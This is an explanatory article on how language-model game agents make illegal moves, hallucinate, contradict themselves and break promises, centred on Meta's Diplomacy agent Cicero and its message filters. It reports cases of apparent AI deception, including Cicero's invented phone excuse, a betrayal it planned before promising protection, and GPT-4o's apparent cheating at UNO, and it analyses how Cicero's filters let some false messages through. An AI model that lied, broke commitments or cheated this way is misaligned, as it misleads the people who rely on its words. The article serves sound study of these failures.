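# Illegal moves and self-contradiction in game-playing language agents

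## How a language model plays a game, and the kinds of error it makes

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to play a game. The model receives the state of the game as text and outputs a move, a message to the other players, or both. Researchers have built such agents for chess, poker, Ludo and hidden-role party games like Werewolf. Perhaps the best known is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy.

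Language-model agents make mistakes that older game programs did not. They sometimes try illegal moves, such as moving a bishop through a pawn, which a chess program from the 1990s never did even if it played badly. An agent that also talks may describe an attack that never took place, or deny a promise that the other players can still read in the message history.

### From board to text and back

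A language model plays a game through two pieces of ordinary software, a game engine and a harness. The engine applies the rules and stores the game state, which is all the information needed to apply them at a given moment, such as where the pieces are and whose turn it is. The harness presents the game to the model, reads its replies and handles the bad ones.

The code of Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, a platform on which language models play each other, shows how a turn works. The engine tracks the position and writes it out in a standard notation. The harness puts that text into a prompt with the name of the player to move and, optionally, the earlier moves or a list of legal ones. The model can reply at any length but is instructed to end with something like "Final Answer: X". A parser looks for the move in the reply and checks it against the legal moves. If the move is legal, the engine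 plays it. If it is illegal, the harness can prompt the model again, a limited number of times.

The engine checks only the move that the parser extracts from the model's reply. In Game Arena, the parser accepts oddly formatted replies, and when a reply fits several legal moves, it picks one at random.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle bad replies. In *MindTopo* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, an illegal action uses up a step, and by default the model sees the unchanged puzzle without an explanation. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) asks again, up to 60 times, when it cannot parse a reply, but it silently changes an illegal action to a call, or to a fold if calling is not allowed. This difference matters when comparing the two studies' error rates, because the simulator's substitution makes an illegal action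 look like a normal move.

### Why prediction does not guarantee a legal move

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

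No term in that product refers to the rules of the game. "Nf3", knight to f3, is one of the most common strings in any collection of chess games, and a model may give it a high probability even when no knight can reach that square. Training on many games teaches a model which moves tend to follow which, and often that is enough. But Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, call this fragile pattern-matching and blame it for frequent illegal moves. They also say that asking a model directly for moves works poorly on games missing from its training data.

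An extreme case comes from *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), which tested two small models on a newly invented strategy game. When the models answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal. The prompt included the rule that a player may not train a unit in an occupied city, but attempts to do so made up 75% of one model's invalid moves and 43% of the other's.

Developers can restrict a model's choice of tokens to those that fit a required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that, after each token, the software works out which tokens could come next in that format and sets the probability of all others to zero. On OpenAI's own test of complicated formats, the model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the restriction added. OpenAI warns that the restriction does not prevent mistakes in the content, so an agent can still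 return a correctly formatted data record that contains an illegal move.

Besides its training, the model relies on its context window, which is all the text it can refer to while producing a reply, including the reply itself. Each reply becomes part of the next input, along with any mistakes in it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 have room for a million tokens, far more than the record of a typical board game. But Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

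The model can also lose access to earlier text. When a conversation outgrows the window, an application may replace it with a summary, which may lose details, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Those details could easily include a promise. On Anthropic's older models, the software also removes the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, so a plan worked out on turn 3 is gone by turn 4 unless the agent included it in its reply.

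### Six errors

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed reply | A reply the engine cannot read as a move at all | Asked for a chess move, the agent answers "I will put pressure on the centre." |
| Illegal move | A readable move that the rules forbid in the current state | The agent moves its bishop from c1 to g5 while its own pawn stands in the way on d2. |
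| False report of the state | A statement about the position or past events that does not match the engine's record | "You have already lost your queen," to an opponent whose queen is still on the board. |
| Self-contradiction | A statement that cannot be true together with an earlier one by the same agent | On day one the agent claims to have been the village doctor from the start; on day two, never to have had any special role. |
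| Denial | A self-contradiction in which the agent says it never made the earlier statement | "I never claimed to be the doctor." |
| Broken commitment | A promised move that the player then does not make | The agent promises to keep its army out of a border province, then marches in. |

The term "invalid action" covers both malformed replies and illegal moves, but not moves that are legal but bad. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) makes this distinction in Connect Four, where dropping a disc into a full column is illegal, while dropping one that lets the opponent win immediately is legal but losing.

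The false report is the clearest case of hallucination, a confident statement that does not match the game state, the rules or what has happened in the game. *Reconceptualizing LLM-Induced Hallucinations as Game Features* (Vi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such statements are judged against the game's own logic, not the outside world, so "France holds Munich" may be true in Diplomacy. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) sorts agents' hallucinations by whether they fail to match the instructions, the history of the interaction or what the agent can currently observe. In a game, examples would be an illegal move, a denial and a false report of the board. The opposite is grounding, where what an agent says matches the game state, the conversation and its own plan.

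None of the six kinds of error is by definition a lie. A speaker lies by saying something they believe is false so that somebody else will believe it. Good evidence that an agent lied would be private reasoning that describes the position correctly, alongside a message that misdescribes it in a way that helps the agent. Without such evidence, the false statement may be a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain because training and grading reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. A confident guess looks the same as a lie in the text of a message. Broken commitments are even harder to classify, because deceit, a change of plan and error can all leave the same record. A lie is not an invalid action either, since the rules of Werewolf and Diplomacy allow lying and good players do it.

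Cheating means knowingly breaking a rule to gain by it. An illegal move gains nothing if a game engine will reject it, so such a move is unlikely to be cheating. Cheating is harder to rule out when no engine checks the moves. In *Trustworthy Game Agents*, Tang, Fang and Shah describe playing the card game UNO against GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. The model played a red Draw Two when the only one in the deck was already on the discard pile. They called this cheating, and when challenged, the model immediately admitted that the play was illegal.

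The admission is weak evidence of cheating. In a game of tic-tac-toe that neither side could win, another OpenAI model resigned because its opponent told it to, and the three players remark on how readily it went along with them. They also dealt GPT-4o seven cards without saying which seven, so it had no actual hand to cheat with.

An engine can detect invalid actions by itself, because the rules define the legal moves in every state and the engine can check whether a move is among them. Detecting the other four errors requires a person or another program to read the conversation. The reader has to compare a message with the engine's record to find a false report, with earlier messages to find a contradiction or denial, and a promise with the move that followed to find a broken commitment. Deciding whether any of these errors was deliberate also requires evidence about the agent's plan.

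### How small error rates add up

If each of an agent's moves is legal with probability p, independently of its other moves, the chance of n legal moves in a row is pⁿ. An agent that makes legal moves 99% of the time would get through a 40-move game without an illegal move in about 67% of games (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). At 98%, it would do so in about 45% of games.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many moves a model can make before its chance of having made no errors falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). When s is 50%, this gives about 34 moves at 98% accuracy per move, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a single move can therefore make a large difference over a long game.

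Measured rates of illegal moves vary widely between models. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on single positions from the board game Ludo, found illegal moves in under 1% of answers from DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 4% from Qwen-Plus and about 40% from the small Qwen-2.5-7B. By the formula, a model with a 4% rate would complete only about one 40-move game in five without an illegal move.

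But Qwen-Plus's error rate varied with the position. It failed 43% of the time when the dice would move a piece past the finish. A single average doesn't show this variation, and the risk of error in a real game depends heavily on how often such positions come up.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful because a model's earlier mistakes stay in its context. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived turn by turn. They then inserted wrong totals into the history at a chosen rate. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. It is therefore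 unclear how far the result applies to newer models that keep that reasoning.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model count records in a ledger and changed one of its past answers so that the count was ten too high. The count stayed ten too high in all 20 runs. When each new message included a reminder of the correct value, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. A harness that prints the full board every turn gives the agent this kind of reminder about the pieces, but usually nothing reminds it of what it has promised or claimed.

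The evidence on illegal moves is more mixed. Gumaan tested how eight very small models respond after the transcript records a failed move. When the recorded move was one that the models had given less than a 1% chance and never picked, it became their top choice in 22% of cases. When it was one that the models themselves favoured, as is usual in play, recording the failure reduced how often they chose it from 66% to 32%, which is still a high rate for a move the referee has just refused.

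If errors do come in bunches, the 67% should be higher, which may be surprising. At an average error rate of 1%, 1,000 games of 40 moves would contain 400 illegal moves. Scattered at random, these would affect about 330 games. In bunches of four, they would affect only about 100, though each of those games would go much worse.

### Recall and precision

Most errors in conversation have to be found by reading it, so researchers often build a detector, usually another model, to flag them. Two numbers describe how well the detector works: recall, the share of real errors it catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors.

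Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages, of which 50 contain an error. The detector flags 60 messages, 40 of them correctly. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. It misses ten errors, and if the harness blocks every flagged message, it also blocks 20 that contain no error. Flagging every message would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 5%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same detector checks a better agent, with 10 errors in 1,000 messages, it still catches 80% of the errors (8) and wrongly flags about 2% of the good messages (21). Precision drops to about 28%, so nearly three in four alarms are false.

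## Cicero: how a Diplomacy player with legal plans came to say impossible things

Cicero was the first program to play Diplomacy at a strong human level while negotiating in ordinary English. Meta entered it anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

Cicero gave its armies and fleets legal orders because a planning program chose them. But the part of Cicero that wrote its messages sometimes described moves that had never happened, proposed plans that could not work or contradicted an earlier message. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a paper in *Science* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, describes the system. Most of the detail about errors is in its much longer supplement, for which Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) are the contacts.

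### The rules of Diplomacy

Each of the seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. A player with 18 supply centres wins outright, but most games end earlier, by agreement or at a fixed date. The players then score points for the centres they hold.

Each spring and autumn turn begins with a negotiation period, when any two players can talk privately. In Cicero's league this lasted five minutes. Then all players submit their orders at the same time. No agreement is binding, and players find out whether the others kept their word only when it is too late to respond.

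A unit (an army or a fleet) can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. A supporting unit stays in place and adds its strength to another unit's move or defence. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied region succeeds only if the attacker has more support than the defender. Players negotiate largely because they can support each other's units.

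In a sample turn that Brown and colleagues print, Austria's army in Serbia attacks Bulgaria with support from an Austrian fleet in Greece. A Turkish army is holding Bulgaria with support from another in Constantinople. The attack is two against two, so it fails and neither side moves. On the same turn, a Russian fleet in Sevastopol and a Turkish fleet in Ankara both try to enter the empty Black Sea, and both stay where they were.

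Players call this last result a bounce. They often arrange one because it keeps a region empty without either side having to trust the other to stay out. The *Science* paper includes the sample message "Bounce in the English Channel?"

### From plan to message

Cicero had two main parts, a planner that chose moves and a dialogue model that wrote messages. The planner first had to predict what the other six players would do. It started from an imitation model, trained on human games, which estimates from the board and the conversation how likely a person is to give each set of orders. It also used estimates of how good each position is for each player, which it had learned by playing against itself. It then assumed that each player i picks the probabilities πᵢ of their possible orders so as to maximise

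Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score given what everyone else does (π₋ᵢ), τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far πᵢ departs from that prediction. With a large λ, the planner predicts that the player will do what people usually do after such a conversation, and with a small λ, it predicts whatever has the highest expected score.

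Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees and asks France to pull back its fleet, the planner assigns an 85% probability to an English withdrawal and orders the French fleet back. If England responds with hostility, the planner assigns a probability of about 90% to an attack and keeps the French armies on the coast. If England also asks France to leave Kiel and Holland, the planner rejects the request because it would leave France too exposed.

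After making its predictions, the planner chose Cicero's orders. From the orders that the recipient of the next message might plausibly give, it also chose those that were best for Cicero. Both sets of orders went into the intent, the plan on which Cicero based its next message. The intent also included likely orders for the following turns, but to save time these came from an imitation model, without planning.

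The dialogue model turned the intent into English. It had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Meta built it by taking a model trained on internet text and training it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. The dialogue model's input included the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the intent. Each factor in the previous section's product therefore becomes P(tₖ | x, z, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), where z is the intent and x is the rest of the input.

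Cicero's intent contains only legal orders, and changing the intent changes the message. In one position, Cicero, playing England, asks France to support its move into Belgium when the intent is for England to take Belgium, and offers France support when the intent is for France to take it.

To train the model this way, the researchers needed an intent for every human message, but players don't label their messages with plans. So they trained a second model to predict players' orders from their conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied about their orders. To label a message, they cut off the conversation at that point, added the line "I've entered those orders" from each player, and had this second model predict the orders. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time,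 compared with 77% for a simpler version.

Cicero ran each new message through a set of filters before sending it. The planner recomputed the intents whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero played its most recent plan. An impossible proposal in a message therefore could not become an illegal order by Cicero. It could still affect the game, because the other player might act on it and because the planner based its next predictions on the conversation, including Cicero's own messages.

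### What the intents improved

To find out how much the extra information helped, Meta compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations from human games. Two expert players rated the unfiltered messages without knowing which version had produced them.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
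| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and intent (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement in consistency with the board came from showing the model the game state, which reduced the number of inconsistent messages from 48 to 20. Adding the intent reduced it only from 20 to 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The intent made more difference to consistency with the plan, reducing the number of messages that contradicted the plan from 21 to 9. This is to be expected, since an intent consists of orders for this turn and the next few, and contains nothing about what has already happened.

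Brown and colleagues give two reasons for using intents. The planner could choose proposals that were good for both players, and the dialogue model no longer had to work out which moves were legal or sensible. A model that sees only the conversation has to guess whether an army in Munich can reach Burgundy, whereas a model given an intent only has to put into words an order that the planner has already checked.

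The ratings have some weaknesses. Both experts were members of the research team, and they had picked the situations for being interesting, so the error rates may not be typical of a whole game. Humans had also written all the earlier messages in those conversations, whereas in a real game the model had to continue from its own messages, including the bad ones. The experts did not separately rate whether a message was consistent with the same player's earlier ones, so the figures are of little use for measuring self-contradiction.

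Simulated games showed no benefit from intents. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content, so the version that could send more messages did at least as well. People are more likely than the imitators to notice a message that makes no sense.

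Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, where copies of Cicero played each other 180 times. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these were Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The messages about moves did best, but were worth only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. Cicero's strong results are therefore poor evidence that its messages made sense, because the planner could do well without them.

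### The errors that remained

The paper describes control through intents as imperfect, and the dialogue model sometimes contradicted the plan it was supposed to express. Brown and colleagues report that, before filtering, it often wrote about moves that had never happened or discussed impossible plans. It also frequently contradicted the game state and its own earlier conversations.

The model had particular trouble with numbers. Its counts of armies or territories tended to be off by one or two, which matters in a game decided by how many supply centres each player controls. Cicero also had a special check for mistakes with words like "can't" and "won't", because one wrong negation can turn an offer of peace into a threat.

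The model also had little ability to discuss what would have happened under a different plan or to explain a complicated set of orders. This was probably because the planner chose orders by comparing expected scores but passed on only the orders. After a word like "because", the dialogue model had to generate a reason itself. That reason would resemble one a human player might give in that position, but it might not be why the planner chose the orders.

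Cicero also made up details unrelated to the game it was playing, about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. Brown and colleagues explain that players often discuss these subjects in the training data, but the model had no facts about them. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known case in which Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

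Park and colleagues call Cicero's phone excuse a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, so they do not need to show that Cicero believed anything. But the planner could not have planned the excuse, because its intents contained only orders. Imitation is enough to explain it, since people who disappear from an online game for ten minutes often say that they were on the phone.

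Bakhtin and colleagues also found that errors led to more errors, because the model imitated the style of its earlier messages. One short or incoherent message made others more likely. People made this worse when they asked Cicero to explain a mistake, since explanations were one of the things it did worst. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so this had many chances to happen.

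The supplement includes a self-contradiction that the filters missed. Cicero, playing Austria, asked whether Italy could move its army in Venice to Piedmont and its army in Apulia to Venice. Italy said this was the plan. Later, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there instead. Italy, played by one of the researchers, protested that the move had been Cicero's idea but agreed to hold, and Cicero replied that everything was fine in that case.

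Both of Cicero's messages may have matched its plan when it wrote them. After every message, the planner recomputed the intent, including the orders Italy should give. If the best Italian move changed from entering Venice to holding it, messages that accurately expressed each intent would contradict each other. This explanation is an inference, because the supplement does not show the intents behind the two messages. If it is right, matching messages to plans more closely would not have prevented the contradiction. Cicero would also have needed to detect that its plan had changed and tell Italy.

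Cicero may also have contradicted itself across conversations because Meta ran a separate machine for the conversation with each opponent, so that it could answer quickly enough for five-minute turns. A message from Turkey did not interrupt the machine writing to Italy, so the message to Italy could be slightly out of date. Brown and colleagues mention this as a drawback of the design but do not measure how many errors it caused.

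### The bounce in Sevastopol

Filip Sondej analysed Cicero's published conversations and found negotiations that had become stuck on a hallucination. In one example, from *Escalation and stubbornness caused by hallucination* (Sondej, 2023), Cicero argued for a bounce in Sevastopol. Sondej points out that this was impossible, because a bounce requires an empty region and Sevastopol was not empty. Cicero kept arguing for it after the human player objected.

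In the Black Sea example, two fleets tried to enter an empty region, blocked each other and left it empty. The proposal can't work the same way if a unit is already in Sevastopol and stays there, because the two players have no empty region to protect. A second unit that moves in is attacking the first.

The order to move into Sevastopol would itself be legal. Diplomacy allows a unit to attack an occupied neighbouring region without support, though the attack then fails. Cicero's mistake was in what it said the orders would achieve. This was therefore a hallucination rather than an illegal move, and checking the orders against the rules would not have caught it.

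A planner with legal moves could have led to this message in at least two ways. The dialogue model may have departed from its intent altogether. Sondej favours this explanation and writes that the language model normally follows the plan but can "get derailed". Alternatively, the intent may have contained a legal move into Sevastopol that the model described with the wrong word. Human players often write "bounce" when two units are heading for the same place, and the model may have learned the word without learning that the place must be empty. Deciding between these explanations would require the intent behind each message, which Sondej does not give.

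Cicero's persistence is easier to understand. Once it had proposed the bounce, the proposal was part of the conversation that the model used to write its next message. The human's objection probably mentioned the bounce too, which would make it more prominent. In Serval's ledger experiment, a wrong count also persisted until a reminder corrected it. Cicero's model received the board with every message, which ought to have worked as a reminder, but the board only lists where the units are. The model still had to work out that a unit in Sevastopol makes a bounce there impossible, and nothing in its input stated that rule.

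The planner could also have prolonged the argument. An objection changed Cicero's plan only if it changed the planner's predictions enough to make other orders more attractive. Otherwise, the dialogue model received the same intent again and had to express it another way, which would look like stubbornness to the human player.

Sondej adds that hallucinations in Cicero's games were quite rare, because the filters caught most of them. The Sevastopol conversation shows how an error could continue once it got past the filters, but not how often this happened.

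### Promises and changes of plan

The constant replanning also affected promises. Cicero's messages were honest in a limited sense. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, the dialogue model is meant to communicate what the strategy model actually plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it generally would not lie about what it was doing, although it sometimes withheld a message or left something out when honesty would have been a disadvantage.

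But a message could be true when Cicero sent it and false by the end of the turn. The planner chose the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

where u(a) is Cicero's expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. Promises entered the calculation only through τ. Suppose Cicero has promised to stay out of a province, and the imitation model considers keeping the promise 100 times as likely as breaking it. Keeping it then gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will break the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points, in a game where the average score is about 14%.

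Cicero's planner predicted how other players would respond to a conversation, but only for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how Cicero's messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. A human player who breaks a promise expects it to hurt them later, but the planner left out most of this later harm.

Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as a form of deception when a player breaks a promise by changing plans without telling the partner, even if the player did not mean to deceive. The partner may have relied on the promise.

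Park and colleagues argue that changes of plan cannot explain all of Cicero's broken promises. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the promise, so a later change of plan cannot explain it.

They are right about the order of events, and the case is strong evidence against the claim that Cicero's promises were always sincere. It is less clear whether the system planned to deceive England. An intent lists orders for the next few turns and cannot represent a conditional promise ("if anyone invades, I will defend you"), so the dialogue model may have produced this one by imitating what people write to a neighbour they are about to attack. But one of Cicero's filters discarded messages that would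 lower its expected score. Such a filter tends to remove warnings and let reassurances through, so it could favour deceptive messages even though the planner never chose to deceive anyone.

### How denial could arise

The paper and the supplement include no example of an outright denial. When Italy confronted Cicero about Venice, Cicero neither admitted nor denied having suggested the move. In another game, when a player asked why Cicero had attacked despite a non-aggression agreement, it justified the attack by saying it had expected the other player to attack first. The explanations below are therefore inferences about what this design could produce, and the researchers did not test them as causes of denial.

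The most obvious possible explanation is imitation. Diplomacy players lie, and a player accused of breaking a promise may well deny making it. A model trained to predict what people write next will learn that such denials often follow such accusations. It does not have to check whether the accusation is true, because honest and dishonest players write the same words.

Meta's efforts to remove lies from the training data would not have prevented this. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but Meta did this only for the model that labelled messages with intents. The dialogue model also learned from the other messages. The method for finding lies also targeted only broken promises. It estimated how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" after the orders became public. It would probably have missed a player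 who kept every promise but falsely denied having made a remark.

Brown and colleagues tested a related weakness in an imitation model that predicts orders. In one example, England was about to move an army to Norway, and the model gave that move a probability of about 94%. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to move the army to Belgium, although England had never agreed to this. The model now gave Belgium 85%. In human games, people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treated the message as evidence of one.

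Cicero's planner corrected this mistake for orders because it also evaluated how good a move was, but it made no such check on statements about the past. If the dialogue model had the same weakness, it might confirm a false claim about its earlier messages as readily as it denied a true one, depending on how the other player phrased the claim.

Another possible cause is the length of the model's input, which Meta cut off at 2,048 tokens. A game had 292 messages over 16 turns with negotiation, or about 18 per turn. At a guess of 20 tokens per message, including the names of the sender and recipient, the whole conversation would take up nearly 6,000 tokens. The board, the orders and the intent also needed space, which leaves room for perhaps the last three turns of messages. By 1906, a promise from 1902 would no longer be in the input. If an opponent brought it up, the input would contain the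 accusation but not the promise, and a denial would be consistent with that input.

The context limit could not explain why Cicero would deny something it had written a minute earlier, since the recent conversation fit easily within it. This explanation also would not apply to a current model, which has room for the whole game.

Cicero also kept no separate record of its commitments. Its intents covered present and future orders, and its list of past orders showed only what each player had done. The only record of a promise was the original message, which the model had to find and recognise as a promise before it could answer truthfully. A list of promises ("promised Italy in spring 1903: no army in Trieste") would have taken up little space and would not have disappeared when the conversation grew too long.

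These explanations lead to different predictions, and a researcher could test them because Meta has released Cicero's code and models. The researcher could accuse Cicero of breaking a promise it had made, first with the promise still in its input, then with the promise cut off, and then with a reminder added. If the input limit causes the denials, they should become common only when the promise is missing. If Cicero is imitating human liars, it should sometimes deny the promise even with the reminder in its input.

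## Cicero's message filters: what they caught and what they cost

Because Cicero's dialogue model made so many mistakes, Meta put a set of filters between the model and the other players. In tournament games, the main group of filters rejected 53% of the messages the model wrote. This removed most of the nonsense but also many sensible messages. Meta did not train any filter specifically to recognise a denial.

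### How the filtering worked

Researchers call this method generate-and-filter. The dialogue model chooses each token partly at random, so it can write many different messages from the same input. Cicero generated a draft, ran it through the filters and discarded it if any of them rejected it. The filters did not correct the draft or pass the reason for rejection back to the dialogue model, so the next draft was another random sample from the same input.

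Brown and colleagues describe four kinds of filter. Sixteen classifiers detected nonsense, one check compared the draft message with Cicero's planned orders, and another estimated how the draft would affect Cicero's score. The rest were simple rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases.

### Making bad messages on purpose

A classifier here is a model that reads a message and estimates the probability that it is nonsense. To train one, the researchers needed examples of good and bad messages. The dialogue model's training data contained good messages, but the researchers had no similar collection of bad ones, so they made their own by altering human messages or having weak models write new ones.

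| Method | How the researchers made the bad example | Mistake it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Replace a country or place with another, so that "Move to Paris this turn" becomes "Move to Picardy this turn" | Naming the wrong place or player |
| Deleted history | Keep the human message but delete one to three of the messages before it | A reply that does not follow from the conversation |
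| Filled gaps | Hide half of a human message and have a model fill the gaps without the board or the conversation | Plausible details that are wrong in this game |
| Weak writer | Have a model write the whole message from a short piece of the conversation, without the board | Messages that ignore the position |
| Weak explanations | Have the weak writer finish a sentence such as "I moved to the English Channel because" | Invented reasons |
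| Altered numbers | Fill gaps with a model trained further on messages containing numbers | Miscounted armies or territories |
| Altered negations | Fill gaps with a model trained further on messages with words like "can't" and "won't" | Saying the opposite of what was meant |

The gap-filling model could imitate how Diplomacy players write but had no information about the current game. If a province was missing from a request for support, the model would fill in one that players often mention, which might be far from the units involved. A classifier that also received the board could learn to recognise such mistakes. But the gap-filling model must sometimes have produced good messages, which the classifier then learned to reject.

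The 16 classifiers differed in the bad examples they trained on and in how much of the board, the conversation and the plan they received. Cicero rejected a draft if any classifier gave it a probability of nonsense above that classifier's own threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying random combinations.

This rule favours recall over precision. Suppose two independent classifiers each catch 80% of nonsense and wrongly flag 10% of sensible messages. Rejecting a message when either flags it catches 96% of the nonsense but loses 19% of the sensible messages. Rejecting it only when both flag it loses 1% of the sensible messages but catches 64% of the nonsense.

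Cicero's classifiers often flagged the same drafts. In tournament games, each one flagged between 0.8% and 19.7% of drafts, and together they rejected 53%. If they had been independent, they would have rejected about 86%. The overlap could mean that many of the drafts they agreed on had obvious faults, that the classifiers shared the same biases, or both.

### How much nonsense got through

Expert players labelled messages from Cicero's development games as sensible or nonsense. Bakhtin and colleagues used 1,448 of these messages to tune the classifiers' thresholds and kept another 362 for evaluation. They report that the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense messages in the evaluation set, or about 80 of 96.

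That figure does not show how many sensible messages the classifiers rejected, but the tuning set allows an estimate. It contained 348 nonsensical messages. With the final thresholds, the classifiers caught 90.2% of these and rejected 63.19% of all messages. The numbers in this table are calculated from those figures.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 314 | 34 | 348 |
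| Sensible | 601 | 499 | 1,100 |
| Total | 915 | 533 | 1,448 |

The classifiers rejected about 55% of the sensible messages, and nearly two out of three messages they rejected were sensible (34% precision). Filtering reduced the share of nonsense messages from 24% to 6.4%. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at these rates about 8 would have been nonsense, compared with about 31 without the classifiers.

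These figures overstate how well the filter worked because the researchers chose the thresholds to work well on the same messages. Recall was lower on the evaluation set. If the classifiers also rejected 63% of the messages in that set, about 12% of those that passed were nonsense, which would mean about 15 per game.

In the tournament games, the classifiers rejected 53% of all drafts, so they probably rejected a slightly smaller share of the sensible ones than on the tuning set. The drafts may also have contained less nonsense. Of 1,457 messages that an earlier version of Cicero sent in the same league, experts labelled 15% as nonsense. With that rate, a recall of 83% and a rejection rate of 53%, the calculation gives about 7 nonsensical messages per game. The estimate of 8 is therefore plausible, but only a rough guide.

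Wrongly rejecting a message did less damage than readers might infer from these numbers, because Cicero could write another. It needed an average of 2.72 drafts to get one past the classifiers at the tuning-set rejection rate (1 / (1 − 0.6319)), and about 2.1 at the tournament rate. The extra drafts took computing time, which mattered because turns lasted five minutes and producing a message took 10 to 30 seconds.

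In the simulated games against imitators of human players, Cicero scored 35.8% without the nonsense classifiers and 32.0% with them. The difference could be chance, and because the imitators largely ignored the content of messages, it is weak evidence about whether the classifiers helped against people. Measuring that would require testing Cicero against people with the classifiers turned off.

### The risk of bland messages

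A filter can reduce errors by rejecting anything specific. A message like "Ok" is almost never wrong, but a request to support an army from Vienna into Galicia can name the wrong unit, the wrong province or an impossible move. Bakhtin and colleagues recognised that their classifiers might reject detailed plans and let bland messages through.

To check for this, the researchers compared the messages that passed with the full set. The median length fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so filtering had little effect on the typical length of longer messages. They also counted how many messages mentioned countries, places, units or numbers. Most of the classifiers trained on filled gaps had little effect on either measure.

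Other methods did worse. The researchers tried rejecting any message that contained a token to which the dialogue model had assigned a very low probability. When they set this filter strictly enough to catch most nonsense, the remaining messages were shorter and less specific, probably because province names are harder to predict than ordinary words, even when they are correct. The classifiers trained on swapped names also tended to remove messages that mentioned specific places and players.

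The evidence suggests that the final set of classifiers did not make Cicero much blander, but message length and the use of names are indirect measures of blandness. For example, "We should talk about Galicia at some point" is longer than 30 characters and mentions a province, but contains no proposal.

One of Cicero's simple rules was meant to stop one dull message from leading to another. It rejected a message of fewer than 20 characters if it was the first to that player in the turn or if the previous one was also that short. The rule removed 10% of a sample of 1,330 drafts.

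### Checks on the plan, the score and the wording

The intent check was meant to catch messages that contradicted Cicero's own plan. An imitation model, like the one in the planner, estimated the probability of Cicero's planned orders, a, first without the draft and then as if Cicero had sent it. Cicero rejected the draft if

P(a | conversation + draft) − P(a | conversation) < −0.005

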